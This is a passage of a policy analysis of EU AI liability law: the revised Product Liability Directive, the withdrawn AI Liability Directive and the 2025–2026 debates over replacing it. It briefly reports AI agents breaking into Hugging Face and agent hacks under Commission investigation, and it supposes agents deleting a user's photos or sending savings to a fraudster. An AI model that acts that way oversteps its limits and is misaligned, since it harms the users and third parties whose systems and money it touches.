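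The letter had a good point about one clause. Parliament wanted the fallback to apply if a defect was possible, and vzbv supported this. Since a defect is almost always possible, the clause would have come close to reversing the burden of proof in complex cases. The final text requires a defect to be likely. Three days after the deal, AmCham EU's *Product Liability Directive* (2023) described the group as "encouraged" by the Council's account of the deal.

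The letter also rightly called "excessive difficulties" a vague concept. National courts will decide case by case what is too difficult, and their rulings may differ until the EU's Court of Justice gives guidance. The fear of forced settlements is harder to assess. Litigation costs also deter consumers, usually more than companies, and a claimant must show a plausible case before obtaining any documents. The pressure to settle will be greatest in collective actions, where one finding of defect can benefit thousands of people.

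BusinessEurope (2023) still had "strong reservations" after the deal and questioned the need to overhaul a directive that was "working effectively". vzbv had argued in its paper that liability makes people more careful, citing research from North America in which fatal traffic accidents rose by up to 10% after insurance schemes replaced liability. That research supports having liability rules, but it provides little evidence of how much further reversing the burden of proof would improve software safety.

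The think tank ECIPE (2023) objected to covering stand-alone software because of how software is developed and the complex partnerships behind many products. BusinessEurope wanted to cover only software embedded in a device. BEUC's example of a battery-saving app that makes a phone overheat and catch fire is a good answer, since the burn is the same whether the app came with the phone or was installed later. The directive also deals with part of the partnership problem. Each company liable for the same damage owes the victim full compensation and can then seek contributions from the others. A manufacturer that uses a small software firm's code can agree with that firm not to seek a contribution from it.

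### What the directive leaves out

The directive makes manufacturers and other suppliers of a product liable, but not a deployer, meaning a company that only uses the product. If a hospital's staff ignore the instructions for a non-defective diagnostic system and a patient is harmed, the patient cannot rely on the directive and must prove the hospital's fault under national law. A deployer is liable as a manufacturer only if it developed the system itself, presented itself as the manufacturer by putting its own brand on the system, or substantially modified the system before putting it into service.

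Even then, the directive must cover the type of damage. Discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial loss do not give rise to a claim by themselves, so a bank that builds its own scoring system owes nothing under the directive to a customer it wrongly refuses. In 2022, vzbv illustrated the problem for products that act on their own with a smart fridge that orders 200 packs of milk instead of two. It proposed treating products as defective whenever they did not perform as expected, but the fridge's owner would still have had no claim, because the loss would have been purely financial.

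The same gap now affects AI agents, programs that shop, book and pay on a user's behalf. If an agent deletes a folder of private photos, the user can claim the cost of recovering them. If it sends the user's savings to a fraudster, the directive almost certainly offers nothing, and the user has to rely on contract law, payment rules or proof of fault. It is also uncertain whether the directive covers theft. vzbv wanted it to cover a laptop stolen after someone hacks a smart door lock, but the final text mentions only damaged or destroyed property.

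The directive also does not settle how to treat bad advice from a chatbot. It counts AI systems as products but excludes "information", and a recital gives e-books and media files as examples. A court could regard a dangerous medical answer as a malfunction of the software or as mere information. Consumer groups had concentrated on connected devices instead.

### National law and the December 2026 deadline

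The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, its old product liability law stays in place. Under general EU law, a consumer cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The same law requires national courts to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay.

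Governments can also keep existing national rules that exclude the development risk defence if they notify the Commission by the same deadline. They can introduce new exclusions only for specific categories of product and only to serve a public interest, and must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. vzbv had strongly supported this option, which allows consumer groups to campaign for exclusions in each member state.

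Most people will not notice a change at once, because a product already on the market at the deadline, such as a smart lock, stays under the 1985 rules even if it injures someone in 2030. The new rules may apply if a later update, or the system's own learning, changes the product so much that it counts as new. Ordinary bug fixes will not do that.

The first court decisions under the revised directive should be easier to track than those under the old law. BEUC (2020) had asked for a registry of product liability cases, and the Commission must now set up a public database of final judgments. It will include only rulings by appeal and supreme courts, so it will miss settlements and most small claims, which would show whether the eased burden of proof works for ordinary consumers.

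## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and the call for a replacement

While the revised Product Liability Directive became law, the AI Liability Directive made little progress. Lawmakers had set it aside until they adopted the AI Act, and in July 2024 the Commission sent them a version adapted to the Act's final wording. According to Stefano De Luca's *AI liability directive*, a chronology from Parliament's research service, the Legal Affairs Committee planned to vote on the proposal in January 2026 and the full Parliament in February. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme for the year that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement".

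### Why the Commission gave up

Resistance had come mainly from national governments. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes their objections, many of which concerned disclosure, the mildest tool in the proposal. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable way of obtaining evidence so early. France doubted that national liability law needed supplementing, and by October 2024 it thought the directive might "do more harm than good". Czechia pointed out that nobody had produced real court cases showing a need for the law. That was a fair criticism, although few cases will reach court if people cannot tell that an AI system harmed them.

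The announcement came on the day US Vice President JD Vance criticised AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Nannini thinks the timing suggests that the Commission was aligning itself with American priorities, though EU officials denied this. Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, treats American influence as possible but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The dates support Frattone's reading, since France had declared its opposition before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. Pressure from Washington may still have made the decision easier. The Commission seems to have been divided. According to Nannini, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was defending it in public on the day his colleagues dropped it.

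"No foreseeable agreement" was a prediction, since neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position and so they had never negotiated. Poland, which chaired the Council at the time, had wanted to continue. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who led Parliament's work on the proposal, warned of a "Wild West" approach to AI liability. But even Voss had said before the announcement that lawmakers would consider dropping the text if they could not create added value, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

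The Commission formally withdrew the directive on 6 October 2025. The Legal Affairs Committee then considered taking the Commission to court, as in a similar dispute over a withdrawn patent bill (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week*). Frattone had expected such a case to fail unless the Commission had given inadequate reasons for its decision. On 3 December 2025 the committee voted not to sue.

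### The open letter of April 2025

On 7 April, two months after the announcement, BEUC and five other organisations wrote to McGrath and to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The others were the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the digital rights group CDT Europe, Enforce (part of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties) and the Firefox developer Mozilla. In their *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), they conceded that the proposal "could be improved" and asked the Commission to start preparing new rules immediately, with liability without fault as their minimum demand.

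The signatories first argued, correctly, that most people cannot prove that a company's faulty use of AI harmed them. BEUC's *Joint letter* (2025), a summary for the public, adds that people often do not know which company in the supply chain is responsible. The signatories then pointed out that the revised Product Liability Directive gives people no claim against a bank or insurer that merely uses someone else's AI system, and no claim for discrimination.

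Their third argument was that a person's chances of compensation should not depend on the country they live in. Frattone cites two rulings as examples of how differently courts treat opaque systems. Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit agency keep its scoring formula secret in 2014, and a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that an automated search for welfare fraud violated the right to private life. But the German case was against a private company and the Dutch case was against the state, so the rulings do not show how the two countries would decide the same claim.

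The signatories also presented new rules as a simplification that would replace 27 national regimes with one. The 2022 proposal would not have done this, because it allowed member states to have stricter rules, an option vzbv had valued. A uniform regime would rule out such rules, as the revised Product Liability Directive mostly does already.

The letter offered no evidence for its claim that liability rules would increase trust in AI and so encourage people to use it. People may well be more willing to use a product if they know someone will pay when it fails. But *BEUC's view on the Consumer Agenda 2025-2030* (2025) cites a Danish survey in which 46.5% of consumers did not trust themselves to recognise whether an app or service contained AI. Those consumers are unlikely to choose an AI product because of the liability rules for AI.

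Finally, the signatories argued that liability rules, unlike the AI Act, impose no compliance costs before a product goes on sale, because they apply only after harm. This is true of formal obligations, but a sensible company would still buy insurance and keep better records in advance. If liability cost companies nothing until an accident happened, it would give them no reason to be more careful. The compulsory insurance that vzbv wanted would also be a cost of entering the market.

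### Whether critics of the proposal could regret its loss

BEUC had called the 2022 rules too weak, but it could consistently regret their withdrawal. Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, so it needed an existing proposal to strengthen. In a September 2024 study, Parliament's research service had suggested doing so by covering general-purpose AI and combining fault-based with strict liability. The proposal also would not have required any country to lower its protection.

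In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, the law professor Andrea Bertolini (2025) compares four options and ranks keeping the proposal unchanged below withdrawing it. Bertolini expected that, if it were adopted, courts would fall back on more familiar national rules, while the weak EU law would stand in the way of a better one. On this view, consumers lost something through the withdrawal only if Parliament and the governments might have agreed on a stronger text, and governments that objected even to disclosure were unlikely to accept strict liability. BEUC's request for a new proposal is therefore easier to defend than its regret over the old one. But a new proposal would need the approval of largely the same governments, and the signatories did not explain how to persuade them.

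### Liability without fault and the insurance customer

The letter's main example was a consumer discriminated against by an insurer's AI system. The signatories thought it unrealistic to expect her to prove that "it was this specific AI system" that had harmed her. Liability without fault would remove the need to prove fault, but she would still have to prove that the system caused the harm.

Suppose a system quotes a woman €1,200 a year for health insurance, and would have quoted €900 if it had not used her postcode as a stand-in for ethnic origin. Under a no-fault rule, she would not have to show that the insurer chose or supervised the system carelessly, but she would still have to show that a system set the price and that her postcode, rather than her age or medical history, added the €300. Only the insurer can rerun the calculation without the postcode. She therefore needs disclosure,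 or a rule that makes the insurer prove that discrimination did not raise the price. BEUC had asked for something close to this in January 2022, but the letter did not repeat the demand.

Data protection law may help her a little. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case that Frattone cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of how an automated system used their data to assess their creditworthiness. The company cannot refuse simply by invoking trade secrets, because a court or authority must weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The same reasoning should apply to an automated insurance quote. An explanation could reveal that the postcode mattered, though it would not prove discrimination.

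The letter's other example, a person who loses welfare benefits because of a risk score, suits no-fault liability better. She can usually appeal against the decision, and if she wins, she has already shown that the authority wrongly withheld her money. A no-fault rule would then spare her from proving that officials were careless in relying on the score.

Bertolini recommends strict liability for high-risk AI. A single operator, who controls the system and profits from it, would pay the victim and could then recover money from other companies in the chain. This would solve the problem in BEUC's summary, that people do not know whom to sue. Bertolini also expects it to make disclosure and presumptions largely unnecessary. That is plausible when a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, because the cause of the injury is obvious, but not for the insurance quote. According to Inside Privacy,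 a blog by the law firm Covington, the study does suggest limited duties to exchange information, but the insurance customer would need those duties to be quite extensive.

The reach of strict liability would also depend on how "high-risk" is defined. The AI Act puts systems that price life and health insurance in that category, but not those for car or home insurance, so strict liability would protect the woman in the example only because she wanted health cover. Bertolini admits that the Act's categories are not based on measured risk and that two similar industrial robots can be classified differently. BEUC made a similar objection to risk categories in 2020. Frattone raises another of BEUC's earlier concerns, that strict liability for everyone who uses a high-risk system, including non-experts, may be disproportionate. Frattone considers rules for particular sectors more feasible.

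### The case for waiting

Parliament was divided. On 20 May 2025 its Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the proposal because it considered a directive premature and unnecessary at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots had taken the same view in February, and the EPP wanted an assessment before any new legislation. Business groups had long made similar arguments. Supporters of the directive in Parliament blamed its withdrawal mainly on pressure from the technology industry for simpler rules.

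Waiting makes sense for harm that the revised Product Liability Directive covers, since courts have yet to apply its presumptions. There is less reason to wait on discrimination, purely financial loss and companies that only use AI, because the directive leaves these out and experience with it won't change that. National law may fill these gaps adequately in some countries, but this can be examined without waiting for product liability rulings.

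The economic argument is less certain than either side suggests. Nannini believes that the withdrawal hurts European start-ups, which must now deal with 27 national regimes, while large American companies can afford lawyers in every country. Frattone, whose account fits the text of the 2022 proposal better, replies in effect that the proposal changed only procedure, so companies would have needed national experts anyway, and that victims lose more from the withdrawal than businesses do.

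Nannini's figures on cost also come from other fields. One is an estimate that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reduced company profits by 8.1% on average. But the GDPR is a common EU law, so the figure is little evidence of the cost of not having one. A 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which Nannini also cites, is more relevant. It found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. The study gives no reason to fear liability as such, but nobody has shown where the costs of strict liability for AI would fall in that range.

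### The dispute in October 2026

Incidents with AI agents revived the question of AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, and that by October the Commission was investigating agent hacks involving OpenAI and Anthropic. At a summit in Dublin that month, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

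Many members of Parliament disagreed. In a debate on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that Socialists and Greens were living on "a completely different planet" and that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

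Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The first part of this answer is well supported, but the second is weaker because fines under the AI Act may punish a company without compensating anyone, as the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei told the same outlet.

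Bringing back the 2022 text would have done little for Hugging Face, however. The text's disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and the company would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. The revised Product Liability Directive does not help either. It compensates only natural persons, and a developer is not liable if it shows that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. Van Sparrentak's demand to cover testing therefore addresses a real gap. Her comparison with an exploding phone charger is mistaken, because a defective AI app that sets fire to a house will be subject to the same no-fault rules as the charger.

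Renew Europe, whose members had helped reject the directive in 2025, raised the question of compensation in November 2026. Its *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) describes a seminar with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Garcia believes that his conversations with chatbots on Character.AI contributed to his death. The group recalled that the Commission had promised to assess whether a new proposal was warranted, and wanted the assessment to consider how easily families can obtain redress. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, observed that parents may see what a chatbot said but have little way of finding out how the company designed it to respond to a lonely child. The revised Product Liability Directive offers such families more than it offers the insurance customer, because it covers death and psychological injury, but only if courts treat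 the chatbot's behaviour as a software defect rather than mere information.

### What BEUC has said since the letter

BEUC appears to have said little about AI liability since April 2025. In its August 2025 paper on the Consumer Agenda, it asked for protection against "unsafe artificial intelligence" and for consumer law to cover immaterial as well as material harm. It wanted the second change made through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on manipulative online practices. The Commission had scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*.

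BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) repeats its earlier demand to ease the burden of proof, this time for unfair commercial practices. If a consumer presents indications of such a practice, BEUC wants the business to have to prove that it complied with the law, and courts to presume that the practice caused the harm. It cites the revised Product Liability Directive as a precedent. These rules could help someone manipulated into buying by an AI-driven shop, but they would not obviously help someone wrongly refused by an insurer's system unless lawmakers treated the refusal as an unfair commercial practice.

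BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its response to the package that amended the AI Act, did not call for new liability rules. It mentioned liability only in passing, when objecting to a weaker duty on companies to train staff who work with AI. Its objection to a change in registration rules may matter more for compensation. The AI Act lets providers decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk area poses no significant risk, and the Commission proposed to stop requiring them to register such decisions. BEUC warned that this would make collective actions less effective. If lawmakers tied strict liability to the high-risk category, as Bertolini recommends, a provider could use the same exemption to avoid strict liability. Without a public register, an injured consumer might not learn of the exemption until the company raised it in court.
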